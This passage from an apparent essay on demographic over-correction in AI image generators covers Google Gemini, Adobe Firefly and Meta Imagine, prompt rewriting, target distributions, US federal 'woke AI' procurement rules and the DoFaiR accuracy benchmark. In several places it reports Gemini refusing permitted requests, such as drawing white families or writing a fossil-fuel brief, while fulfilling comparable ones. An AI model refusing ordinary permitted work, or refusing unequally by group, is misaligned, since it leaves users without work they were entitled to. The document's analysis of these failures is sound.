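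Newton wrote that Gemini was rewriting users' prompts, as ChatGPT had done with DALL·E 3. Robertson's pictures of senators offer a little evidence for this. Gemini introduced the senators as "diverse", a word that was not in the request, so the language model had apparently added the idea itself.

The most detailed account comes from unnamed employees. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article for the website Pirate Wires, cites people close to the project for the following sequence:

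1. Gemini recognizes that the user wants a picture and passes the request to a smaller language model whose only job is to rewrite prompts.
2. The smaller model turns "show me an auto mechanic" into several descriptions, such as an Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat.
3. The image model checks these descriptions against safety policy, draws the pictures and checks them again.

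By Solana's account, Google trained the rewriting model with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small set of new weights to an existing model. A third language model wrote the training examples, following a diversity policy several pages long. One of Solana's sources estimated that the team spent half its engineering hours on diversity. Others said the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before the launch.

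Google did not confirm any of this, and Solana's article is openly hostile to the company. But the technical steps it describes are specific and resemble what OpenAI is known to have done, so they are more credible than its judgments of character. If the description is accurate, "tuning" and prompt rewriting were the same thing, because Google tuned the rewriter.

The design would also help explain the first fault. OpenAI wrote its rule and the limits on it in plain English, which an employee could read and eventually delete. A model that learns from examples learns only the exceptions those examples show. If Google's training set had plenty of auto mechanics and few medieval kings, the rewriter would probably have learned to vary the kings too. This is a guess, because nobody outside Google has seen the examples.

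### Adobe Firefly

In March 2024 the news site Semafor tried the prompts that had embarrassed Google, or close variants, on Firefly, Adobe's image generator. Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, reports these results:

| Request | What Firefly drew |
|---|---|
| German soldiers in 1945 | Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany |
| The Founding Fathers, and the constitutional convention of 1787 | Scenes that included Black men and women |
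| Vikings | Black Vikings |
| A comic book character of an old white man | One old white man, plus a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman |

The last request differs from the others because the user specified the character's race, age and gender. OpenAI's announced rule for DALL·E 2 would have left such a request unchanged. Albergotti also found an Adobe customer who had complained about the same problem in May 2023, nine months before Gemini could generate images of people. The customer was making a comic with an elderly white character, and Firefly kept producing one Black, one Hispanic, one Asian and one white version.

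Adobe replied that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events". This is a fair defense of the images of the soldiers and the convention, but not of the comic book character, because Adobe sells Firefly for that kind of creative work. The company admitted that the pictures were "inadvertently off base" and said it could fix such problems by retraining the model or adjusting filters.

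Adobe also said that it trained its models on "diverse datasets" to avoid stereotypes, so some of Firefly's variety may come from the training images rather than from a rule applied to each request. Albergotti thinks the designers' efforts to avoid stereotypes produced the errors. He describes hidden instructions as a common industry method but does not quote any from Adobe.

### Meta's two opposite problems

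Meta's generator, Imagine, was available inside Instagram and Facebook messages. On March 1, 2024, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported that Imagine drew Black popes and a diverse group of Founding Fathers. The tool also blocked some words, including "Nazi" and "slave". It did not respond to the prompt "pope" but did respond to a request for a group of popes, so users could easily get around the block by accident.

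Two other results were not diverse. For "a group of people in American colonial times", Imagine drew a group of Asian women, and for "Professional American football players" it drew only women. If a correction produced these pictures, it replaced one uniform group with another.

A month later Meta faced the reverse complaint. In *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man with a white woman*, Sato describes dozens of attempts to get a picture of an Asian person with a white spouse or friend. Only one worked. The others showed two Asian people, even when the prompt said "Caucasian" instead of "white" or described friends instead of a couple. "Asian woman with Black friend" produced two Asian women, though "African American friend" gave a better result. "South Asian man with Caucasian wife" worked once, then failed on the next try.

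CNN ran its own test the next day, which RetailWire's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Faces Difficulties Representing Interracial Couples* (2024) summarizes. When asked for a white woman with an Asian husband, the tool produced an East Asian couple, and some of its pictures for a Black woman with a white husband showed Black couples. By April 10 the tool could draw an Asian man with a white woman but still failed on certain prompts, according to NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together*.

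So Meta's tool put unrequested variety into some pictures and left requested variety out of others. Both failures could happen if they arise at different steps. A rewriter can add an ethnicity to a prompt, while the image model tends to give everyone in a picture the same one. OpenAI had seen a milder form of that tendency in its test with an Asian guitarist and a violinist. This would also explain the colonial Asian women, if the rewriter added "Asian" and the image model applied it to the whole group. This explanation can't be checked, because neither Axios nor Sato reported seeing a rewritten prompt, and Meta did not immediately comment to either.

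Nobody can calculate an error rate for Google, Adobe or Meta from these reports, because users posted pictures that were strange, reporters mostly tried prompts that had already failed somewhere, and no one counted the ordinary requests that came out well. Sato comes closest to a rate, with one success in "dozens" of attempts, but only for one narrow type of request. Results for a single prompt also varied. Engadget got Founding Fathers who were people of color, while Robertson, on February 21, got group shots of almost exclusively white men.

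### Politics, haste or a technical limit

Critics and defenders of Google disagreed about why a company with its resources had released such a product.

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, blamed Google's culture. He had at first accused the company of timidly distorting history out of fear of bad press, but Gemini's written answers changed his mind. The chatbot declined to help promote meat or write a brief about fossil fuels, and would not say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. Thompson saw a consistent political viewpoint in these answers, and argued that a timid company would not express one so openly. Block and Reingold (2024) report in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* that several former employees also blamed a culture that put diversity ahead of excellence.

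This evidence is indirect. The written answers also come from selected screenshots, and they concern text, which may have been tuned separately from images. Former employees' descriptions of the atmosphere at Google don't establish how the image rule ended up without an exception for history. Solana, the harshest of these critics, ends up treating the politics as a symptom of teams working in isolation with nobody in charge.

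Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, gave a simpler reason. *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a video from a gathering at AGI House in San Francisco, in which he said "we definitely messed up" and blamed the failure "mostly" on a lack of thorough testing. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but took a lot of work, and guessed from outside Google that its staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available". Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, told NPR, in an interview carried by LAist, that Google tests its products at length, but on its own employees, who are "in the same bubble".

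In a post on X that Thompson quotes, the polling analyst Nate Silver wrote that requests for groups such as Vikings or hockey players are "the base case, not an edge case". A few minutes of ordinary use should therefore have exposed the fault, which supports the explanation that testing was poor but also makes the poor testing harder to excuse. If Solana's sources are right about the warning before launch, someone did notice the fault, and the failure was the decision to release the feature anyway. Brin's remark and the employees' story cannot both give the main explanation.

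Albergotti attributed the failures to a technical shortcoming. Language models of the time struggled to recognize that their designers wanted variety in some situations and historical accuracy in others, and Albergotti expected more capable models to come closer to solving this. The Firefly test is the best evidence for this view. Adobe had trained Firefly on stock images, openly licensed work and public-domain material, and Meta had used public pictures from Facebook and Instagram, yet both companies' generators made the same mistakes about history as Google's. A quirk of Google's training data could not explain that pattern, and neither could politics peculiar to Google, since Adobe is, in Albergotti's description, a more traditional company that was never a center of employee activism.

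The comparison doesn't show that the companies' values played no part. Each company had decided to counter stereotypes in its pictures, and a critic could reply that the whole industry shares the outlook Thompson objects to. But that outlook explains only why a company would want its pictures of doctors to be varied, not why its generator would draw Black soldiers in Nazi uniform. No one at these companies is known to have wanted those pictures, and according to Solana's sources, Gemini's own team regarded them as the offensive part.

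## What makes a correction an over-correction

A demographic correction becomes an over-correction when it causes a new error by going beyond its purpose, its target or the cases it should apply to. People must be able to say what is wrong with the picture, and the correction must be the cause. In 2024, critics used the term for almost any generated picture that struck them as too diverse. That loose use covers faults with different causes, so fixing one can leave the others in place.

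### Four errors

The complaints about OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Meta sort into four errors.

| Error | What a tester needs to detect it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error: the picture contradicts a known fact | One or more pictures and the historical record | Google's founders as two Asian men | Drop the correction where facts settle who belongs in the picture |
| Request error: the picture contradicts the user's words | One picture and the prompt | Firefly's Black and female versions of an old white man | Let the user's words outrank the rule |
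| Unequal refusal: the system draws one group but not another | Two prompts that differ only in the group | Gemini's Black family, but no white one | Apply the same threshold to every group |
| Overshoot: the mix of people goes past the target | Many pictures and a target distribution | 20 Black doctors in 100, against a target of 6 | Change the weights |

A factual error is a failure of demographic factuality, the match between the people in a picture and the people in the real event or group. The Week's *Artificial history* gives the unusually clear example of Google's founders. Sergey Brin and Larry Page have well-known faces, so the mistake is obvious without a theory of representation.

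Unequal refusal is the weakest fit for the definition, because a refusal doesn't change who appears in a picture. It counts as over-correction when it results from a measure against stereotypes, because a company that tries to widen the range of people its tool will draw defeats that purpose if the tool then refuses to draw one group. Google attributed Gemini's refusals to general caution rather than to the tuning for variety. If that explanation is complete, the refusals were a different fault that happened to appear in the same week.

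### Bias, inaccuracy and over-correction

The best way to tell an over-correction from ordinary model bias is to run the same prompts many times with the correction on and off. A skew that is there with the correction off is model bias, while an error that appears only with it on is an over-correction. A mistake that appears either way, such as a uniform from the wrong war, is plain inaccuracy.

Two errors from earlier audits look alike but have different causes. Stable Diffusion drew darker-skinned people when Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person". When a reporter asked Firefly for an old white man, it drew a Black woman. Only Firefly's error could be over-correction, because Stable Diffusion was uncorrected. Meta's trouble with drawing an Asian man and a white woman probably wasn't over-correction either, since the model seems to have given everyone in the scene the same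 ethnicity.

Switching a correction off does not make a model accurate. GZERO Media describes language models as "stylistic mimics, not sources of truth", and the same is true of image models, which learn what a Nazi uniform looks like without learning who wore it. An uncorrected model draws white German soldiers because its training pictures showed them. Where the training pictures are misleading, the uncorrected model will make errors, such as drawing a general of the Haitian Revolution as a white man.

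Outsiders usually can't turn the correction off to see what changes. The next best evidence is the rewritten prompt, where a term the user never typed, such as "South Asian", suggests that the rewriter added it. For Gemini's images of soldiers, there is also Google's own admission. For Firefly and Meta's Imagine, over-correction is only inferred.

### One hundred doctors

Judging whether a correction overshoots requires a target distribution. Conitzer and Leben show why by comparing four policies for generating 100 pictures of American doctors. By their figures, Black Americans are about 14% of the population and 6% of doctors. The last column below adds the chance that a user who gets four pictures sees at least one Black doctor, which is 1 − (1 − s)⁴, where s is the share of pictures that show Black doctors.

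| Policy | Black doctors in 100 pictures | Chance of at least one in four pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the five census racial groups | 20 | 59% |
| Share of the US population | 14 | 45% |
| Share of actual doctors | 6 | 22% |
| No correction | Perhaps fewer than 6 | 11%, if the share is 3% |

Let p be a group's share of the pictures without the correction, q its share with the correction, and t its share in the target distribution. When the correction is meant to raise the group's share, p is below t. The correction overshoots if q is greater than t, and it leaves the pictures further from the target than before if q − t is greater than t − p.

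Suppose a correction moves the share of Black doctors in the pictures from 3% to 20%. If the target is equal shares, the correction hits it. Measured against the population, the share was 11 points too low and is now 6 points too high, which is an overshoot but still an improvement. Measured against the actual profession, it was 3 points too low and is now 14 points too high, so the new error is more than four times the old one. For someone who thinks the model should be left alone, the target is the original 3%, and any increase is an overshoot. Much of the argument about "overcorrection" is between people who have different targets in mind and haven't stated them.

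A batch of images can also exceed a system's true rate by chance. A system with a true rate of 14% would produce 20 or more Black doctors in about 6% of batches of 100. With a true rate of 6%, that would happen less than once in 100,000 batches. A few screenshots therefore can't establish an overshoot unless it is very large.

The best practical argument for equal shares is that users see few pictures at a time, so a correction that works only across thousands of requests does little for a person who asks for four pictures of doctors. Equal shares also require no statistics, so a company can apply them even to subjects that have none, such as wizards. Conitzer and Leben add that one could argue for "overcorrecting" toward equal shares to compensate for past unfairness. That would not be an over-correction by the definition used here, because a company that aims for 20% and gets 20% has hit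 its target, so critics would have to object to the target itself.

People have good grounds to object to giving the five census racial groups equal shares. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up less than 1% of Americans but would become a fifth of the doctors shown. The shares also depend on which groups are listed. Hispanic is not one of the five, and adding it would lower every group's share from 20% to 16.7%. Conitzer and Leben note that people of Arab and Middle-Eastern descent have complained for years about being counted as white in the census, and a company that uses the same categories would be open to the same complaint.

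Images that match population shares depict what Conitzer and Leben call "the world as it ideally ought to be", a profession that people enter regardless of race. This target weakens the stereotype without inflating tiny groups. But it more than doubles the real share of Black doctors, which makes medicine look fairer than it is. It would also cut the share of doctors shown as Asian by well over half. Asian Americans are roughly 7% of the population, while the statistics that Nizam and Davis's language model found put Asian doctors at 19.7% of the profession. The target also depends on which population is used. OpenAI said it weighted DALL·E 2 by the world's population, and Google spoke of its global user base.

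Each group's share of actual doctors is the easiest target to defend on factual grounds. It is also the only one of the four that applies the same rule to the doctor and the German soldier, since both then look like the people who did the job. The objection is that it reproduces past exclusion in every new picture. If stereotyped pictures do harm, accurate pictures of an unequal profession will do some of the same harm, and a user who asks for four doctors has a 78% chance of seeing no Black doctor. The necessary statistics are also unavailable for many occupations and most countries.

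The case for leaving the model alone is stronger than its critics tend to allow. Conitzer and Leben point out that without corrective instructions, the problems in the training data remain visible to everyone. The user's words also reach the image model intact, and a system with no correction can't over-correct. But Balestri's comparison of two commercial models suggests that an uncorrected model is not neutral either. And the bias is visible mainly to people who count results across many images, since a teacher who gets one white doctor for a slide sees nothing unusual.

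Conitzer and Leben think that if a company corrects at all, the best candidates for the target are population shares and actual shares. Choosing between them requires deciding what pictures are for, which can't be determined through an audit.

### Hard cases

Over-correction is easy to identify in some requests about history. "A medieval English king" refers to a short list of men whose parentage is on record, and all of them were white. Showing a king of another race is a factual error, and showing a queen also fails to follow the request for a king. Gemini produced both when a user asked for a historically accurate medieval British king.

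The prompt "a pope" is harder to judge. The Catholic Church ordains only men, so a female pope contradicts the historical record. Race is less clear-cut, because church tradition counts three popes from the first five centuries as African, and nobody knows what they looked like. The prompt might also mean an invented or future pope. A single Black pope is therefore weak evidence of an error. But a set of pictures showing mostly people of color is wrong for the prompt "Popes throughout the ages."

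For groups like the Vikings, history rules out few individual faces but gives rough proportions. Some people who lived as Vikings had ancestry from outside Scandinavia, so one dark-haired raider with a foreign mother is consistent with the record. Even the German army of 1943 had units of Central Asians and Indians, though an ordinary request for a German soldier is hardly a request for them. The historical proportions are in effect the target distribution, so a tester has to count the people in a set of images and compare. A set of mostly Black and Asian Vikings would be far from that target.

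No single picture generated for "an American woman" can be a factual error or a request error, since American women can be of any race. The remaining possibility is overshoot, which can only be measured against a target share for each group. Suppose a user gets four pictures and none shows a white woman. This should happen only 2.6% of the time if the target share for white women is 60%, but 41% of the time if it is 20%. Google never published its target, so we can't tell how strongly the set that started the Gemini dispute points to overshoot.

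The definition is little help for a fantasy village, because there is no real population to compare the image with. The image should still follow the user's description, and a phrase such as "from Norse legend" creates some expectation about faces, though readers will disagree about how much. A rule that picks a race for each villager separately would also produce families with no visible shared ancestry, like the farm family in the DALL·E 3 complaint. In an invented world, the person inventing it decides whether that is a mistake.

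If a user asks for the Founding Fathers as Black and Latino actors would portray them in a deliberately recast history play, a system that draws white men has made the request error. A picture of Black and Latino founders is right here, though it would be wrong for a request that said only "the Founding Fathers." The definition doesn't settle a request for "a play about the Founding Fathers" that doesn't mention casting, because some real productions recast the roles and others don't.

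### What the Gemini case shows about the aim

People who agreed that Gemini's soldiers were wrong still disagreed about whether Google had been right to try.

Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, defended the aim in Time. She argues that a model that over-represents white people in neutral or flattering scenes spreads a white-dominant view of the world, and she thinks Gemini's developers did well to foresee that. But she thinks they failed to take the next step of working out how people would use the tool and designing for each use. Depicting history was a foreseeable use, but Gemini had a "one size fits all" approach. She would have had the system estimate whether a user wanted historical or varied pictures, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. She suggests that staff with the right skills had too little power to prevent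 this, but says that is a guess.

An opinion column excerpted by OODA Loop makes a similar argument, comparing the model with a human graphics editor, who without thinking varies the demographics in pictures of doctors but not of Nazis. The columnist suspects that Google rushed out a model without that judgment, which people take decades to acquire. Even Ben Thompson, one of the harshest critics of Google's culture, wrote in Stratechery that he could understand the sentiment for "theoretical scenarios", but he objected because many of the images were about actual history.

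Others thought the aim itself was wrong. In the New York Times column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, Douthat (2024) considered the innocent explanation that Google had programmed in diversity for stock images. Douthat also mentioned that Gemini refused to draw white groups but would draw others, which that explanation doesn't cover.

Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, disputes Google's account directly. Smith gives three reasons for doubting that the company had merely forgotten some exceptions:

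- Adding a demand for diversity to every prompt is not what Smith would call "tuning".
- Once complaints spread, the word "diverse" began to appear in Gemini's replies, which looked to Smith like doubling down.
- Gemini explained its nonwhite British monarchs as a way to recognize the diversity of present-day Britain.

Smith concludes that Google was trying to do what Lin-Manuel Miranda did in *Hamilton*, the musical that cast actors of color as America's white founders. Smith admires *Hamilton* and wants Americans to retell their national story so that everyone can feel part of it. But Miranda's audience knows that Alexander Hamilton was not Puerto Rican and takes the casting as a comment, whereas Gemini, in Smith's words, "orders you to accept a lie".

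The comparison explains well why the same recasting delights people in a theater but angers them in a search company's chatbot. It is weaker evidence of what Google intended, because Gemini's explanation of the monarchs is no more reliable than its explanations for its refusals, and a rule that adds "diverse" to every prompt is what a badly scoped rule would look like.

Some people who share the aim of fighting racism also object to inaccurate images. Mind Matters' *Google Gemini Presents a Past That Never Happened* (2024) quotes the journalist Nellie Bowles, who asked of Gemini's diverse 19th-century senators, "Wouldn't you want to show past injustice accurately?" A picture of women of color in that Senate hides the fact that the country kept them out. A factual error can therefore work against the purpose of the correction.

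The technology critic Chris Gilliard thought both camps were arguing about the wrong thing. Gilliard (2024), in *The Deeper Problem With Google’s Racially Diverse Nazis* in The Atlantic, opens by asking whether there is a right way for Google's AI to create fake images of Nazis. Gilliard calls corrections like Google's "synthetic inclusion", a sheen of diversity over a product that will never fully mirror reality, and argues that the product turns its developers' priorities into code that engages users but does not treat them equally. Thao Phan, who had criticized DALL·E 2's hidden words with Fabian Offert, makes a related argument in the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, describing such fixes as brittle and the problems in the data as deeper.

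Gilliard is right that every target reflects somebody's priorities, including the target of leaving the model alone. But not all targets are equally bad, and a user who needs an accurate picture of 1943 is better off getting one. His argument is strongest for faults that changing the mix of people in the images can't fix, such as the poverty in DALL·E's pictures of Kenyan families.

Mitchell's reading best fits the images of soldiers and kings, because Adobe's and Meta's generators made the same kind of mistake as Google's. But no one has fully explained the unequal refusals, which remain the strongest evidence that something was wrong with the aim.

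### The federal rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which restricts the AI that US agencies may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites a factual error by one unnamed model, which changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also cites an unequal refusal by another model, which declined to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races.

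The order's definition of the fault is much broader than its examples. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of what it calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Read literally, this covers every demographic correction, even one that raises the share of Black doctors in generated images from 3% to the true 6%.

The order lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when users seek facts and must prioritize historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts or similar documents. A visible correction for "a doctor" might therefore pass where a hidden one would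 fail. Disclosure would not excuse a correction applied to images of soldiers from 1943, because the truth-seeking principle has no such exception.

Oddly, given its examples, the order applies to models that generate "natural-language responses". Image generators come in only at the edge. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out such orders, issued guidance in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memo by OMB's director, tells agencies to use the guidance for image tools "where practicable". It restates the neutrality principle without the order's phrase "such as DEI". Vendors of language models must supply four things:

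- an acceptable use policy
- a card describing the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts and the results of bias tests. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

If agencies had demanded system prompts, they would have seen the equal-probability clause that users had to extract from ChatGPT. System prompts alone would not reveal a rule trained into a rewriting model, like the one Solana's sources describe at Google, but agencies may also ask about training that affects factual accuracy.

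The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model and only requires vendors to disclose information. The firm still considers it the most significant federal regulation of AI up to then, because the government buys so much.

Critics questioned both the rules' goal of neutrality and their enforcement. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI models is "really just unworkable" and that labs would adjust their speech to whoever holds power. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the principles but finds the enforcement weak. Vendors evaluate themselves, users' complaints go to the vendor, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent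 practicable". Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. That claim is too strong for systems that can look things up, but it does apply to an image model working from learned patterns.

Hickok's most pointed example is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's organization warned OMB that Grok had generated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and doubts about the Holocaust's death toll, but agencies kept using it. The truth-seeking principle is a weak standard for truth if it binds only models that err in one political direction.

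Agencies then had to write the principles into contracts, and they did so in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, requires contractors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and to fix, at their own expense, any bias the government identifies. A model that draws 97 of 100 doctors as white could fail a test for demographic bias. The obvious fix is a demographic correction, which is a fault under the executive order's definition.

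The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, went through three versions of an AI contract clause in 2026. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compare the first two in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March draft named DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma and asked for "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a trade coalition replied that its members cannot "guarantee model neutrality" in systems they don't control.

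The final clause is milder. It no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments and mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a deviation from existing regulations. Formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

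*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the word with which Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change. She said it reflects "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", though the executive order limits how far GSA can retreat. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "unsolicited ideological content" has no clear meaning. The clause sets no target distribution, so a vendor whose image generator draws demographically varied doctors can't tell from it whether a tester will count them as ideological.

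One day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon issued its own instructions in a memo. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the memo treats compliance with the order as mandatory but gives contracting staff templates that each part of the department can adapt to the context and risk of a purchase. The same tool may therefore face one test of neutrality at the Department of Energy, another under a GSA contract and several at the Pentagon.

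## Defaults that depend on context

In February 2024, Google in effect promised that Gemini's default would depend on context. A system with a context-conditioned default has to work out the target distribution for each request, in three steps:

1. It decides whether the request leaves open who the person is. "An old white man" mostly doesn't, while "a doctor" does.
2. If the request names no race or gender, the system checks whether facts settle the matter anyway. It can use what a language model learned in training, or look the subject up.
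3. It then varies the people, writes the facts into the prompt, or leaves the description as the user wrote it.

Writing facts into the prompt can help even when the image model has seen many relevant pictures in training. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) observed in *Beyond Overcorrection* that image models do better when a word states the gender, as "firewoman" does, than when they must infer it from an association, as with "pope". If a rewriter changes "a pope" to "a pope, an elderly man", the model no longer has to infer the gender.

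### Missing a context and inventing one

A system that misses a context varies people's demographics even when the facts or the user's words already specify them, as Gemini did with the soldiers. It can also make the opposite mistake and read a context into an open request. For example, a language model might take "a pirate" to mean a white man and write that into every prompt. The pictures would then show the same skew that the company set out to remove, so users would be less likely to notice the mistake.

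It isn't always clear which of these errors a system has made. *FairImagen* (2025) tests a debiasing method on prompts for historically male roles. Most of the models it compares kept drawing mainly men, but for a blacksmith, the new method and a rival called FairPrompt both drew more women. The paper counts this as contradicting history. That judgment is right if the user means a blacksmith of the past, but women work as blacksmiths today.

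The second step also requires a reliable count to look up, and often none exists for broad requests about the past, such as people at work in a given century. *Synthetic History* (2025) compares generated pictures with a language model's estimates of who did what in each period, and warns that these estimates are coarse and carry the model's biases. An image generator that relied on such estimates would have the same problem.

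### A fix that held for one wording

Image search had a similar problem years before image generators did. The University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015) reported that women made up 11% of the people in Google's top 100 image results for "CEO", but 27% of American chief executives. Google later changed its results, and those for "CEO" came to match the workforce statistics.

In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* (2022), Feng and Shah tried close variants of that search. On both Google and Bing, "CEO United States" returned almost all men and "CEO UK" returned only men. Searching for "chief executive officer" also gave a noticeably different share of women from "CEO", though the gap was smaller further down the results. They then searched for ten occupations with and without "United States" on Google, Baidu, Naver and Yandex, collecting up to 200 images per search and more than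 18,000 in total. Adding "United States" changed the share of women on all four.

Chirag Shah told the University of Washington that his lab had wondered whether the bias "had only been fixed on the surface". The results fit that suspicion but can't confirm it, because nobody outside Google knows how Google changed the ranking. Adding a country to the search might also bring up news photographs of particular executives instead of stock photographs, which would change the mix even if the fix had no flaw. Whatever the cause, a page of American chief executives with almost no women shows too few women compared with the workforce statistics.

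Google's fix for its search results missed requests that needed it, while Gemini applied its correction too broadly. Google's testers could have found both faults by trying a few similar requests.

Feng and Shah also tested three ways to reorder the results. They measured bias by how far the gender mix in the top results was from the mix in the real workforce, using average Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero means a perfect match. The table compares random shuffling, at the highest setting they tried, with an algorithm that uses the workforce statistics.

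| Google search | Original order | Random shuffling | Reordering with workforce statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CEO United States" | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.021 |
| "biologist United States" | 0.138 | 0.071 | 0.018 |
| "computer programmer United States" | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.034 |
| "truck driver United States" | 0.056 | 0.088 | 0.007 |

Shuffling helped where the original bias was large, but it made the results for truck drivers and computer programmers worse on average. The algorithm that used the statistics improved the results for all four occupations, but it needed a reliable figure for each one. Such figures are available for American truck drivers but not for most subjects people ask an image generator to draw.

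### DoFaiR and the cost of a diversity instruction

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed test of historical accuracy. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a real event since 1700 and a group of people who took part in it, such as the delegates to a convention. It also lists the group's dominant race or gender and every race or gender present.

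GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the events and then labeled them from Wikipedia passages. Two student volunteers checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

For each case, Wan and colleagues asked an image model for the faces of representative members of the group. A program called FairFace found the faces and assigned each one to one of seven races and one of two genders. The researchers then compared the picture with the answer key on four measures:

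- Dominant-group accuracy is the share of the possible groups that the picture correctly shows as dominant or not dominant.
- Involved-group accuracy is the share that it correctly shows as present or absent.
- A weighted F1 score combines false additions and omissions among the groups present.
- Diversity divergence is the number of groups shown minus the number really present, divided by the number of possible groups.

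Suppose the real group was entirely white and the picture has two Black faces, one white face and one East Asian face. The picture wrongly shows Black people as dominant and white people as not dominant, but it is correct for the other five races, so its dominant-group accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. It wrongly includes two races, so its involved-group accuracy is also 5/7. It shows three races instead of one, which gives a divergence of (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

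A picture can therefore get the main fact wrong and still score 71%. If every case had a single dominant race, a system that picked one race at random would score

(1/7) × 1 + (6/7) × (5/7) = 37/49, or about 76%.

The 600 cases list 753 dominant races in total, because some groups had more than one. That lowers the score for random guessing to about 73%.

Wan and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 with no added instruction and with two diversity instructions from earlier research. One added "from diverse racial groups" to the request. The other added the condition that anyone could belong to the group, whatever their skin color or race. They also tried three ways to repair the damage. The simplest told a language model to think step by step. The other two are forms of what they call fact-augmented intervention, in which a language model describes the real makeup of the group and the system adds this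 description to the prompt. In one form the language model relies on its training, and in the other it summarizes passages retrieved from Wikipedia. These are the results for race, in percent:

| What DALL·E 3 received | Dominant race, "diverse" wording | Dominant race, "anyone" wording | Races present, "diverse" wording | Races present, "anyone" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4 | 77.4 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
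| Diversity instruction | 72.3 | 72.2 | 56.6 | 56.4 |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 77.9 | 79.1 | 64.8 | 62.9 |
| Instruction and facts from a language model | 80.0 | 77.1 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 78.2 | 81.1 | 68.6 | 69.5 |

The diversity instruction lowered dominant-race accuracy by about 5 points and involved-race accuracy by about 8. It raised diversity divergence from 19.0% to 28.4% with one wording and 31.0% with the other, so the average picture went from 1.3 races too many to 2.0 or 2.2. But roughly four-fifths of the dominant-race error was not due to the instruction, since DALL·E 3 was 22.6 points short of a perfect score without it and about 28 points short with it.

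OpenAI's hidden prompt rewriting might have caused some of the earlier baseline error, but it was probably not the main cause. Wan and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through the API with its default settings, and developers were still finding unrequested ethnicities in the API's rewritten prompts in 2024, so the baseline may already include a correction. However, Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has no language model that rewrites the user's prompt, scored nearly the same as DALL·E 3 without any instruction: 78.2% for the dominant race and 63.7% for the races present. It is more likely that the image models encode too little information about who took part in these events and that the face classifier makes mistakes.

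Retrieved facts raised accuracy above the uncorrected baseline with both wordings, which is the best evidence so far for a lookup step. The gain is somewhat inflated, though, because Wan and colleagues retrieved the facts from Wikipedia with the same kind of queries they had used to write the answer key, so the method had access to much the same material. A company's system would have to answer questions for which nobody had prepared the search.

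Wan and colleagues criticize step-by-step reasoning more than their results for race justify. They describe a case in which the language model correctly identified the participants in an event as all men, then followed the diversity instruction and produced a plan that changed this. But reasoning alone brought dominant-race accuracy back to the baseline or slightly above it. It failed on gender, where accuracy for the groups present stayed near 70%, compared with 78.4% before the instruction.

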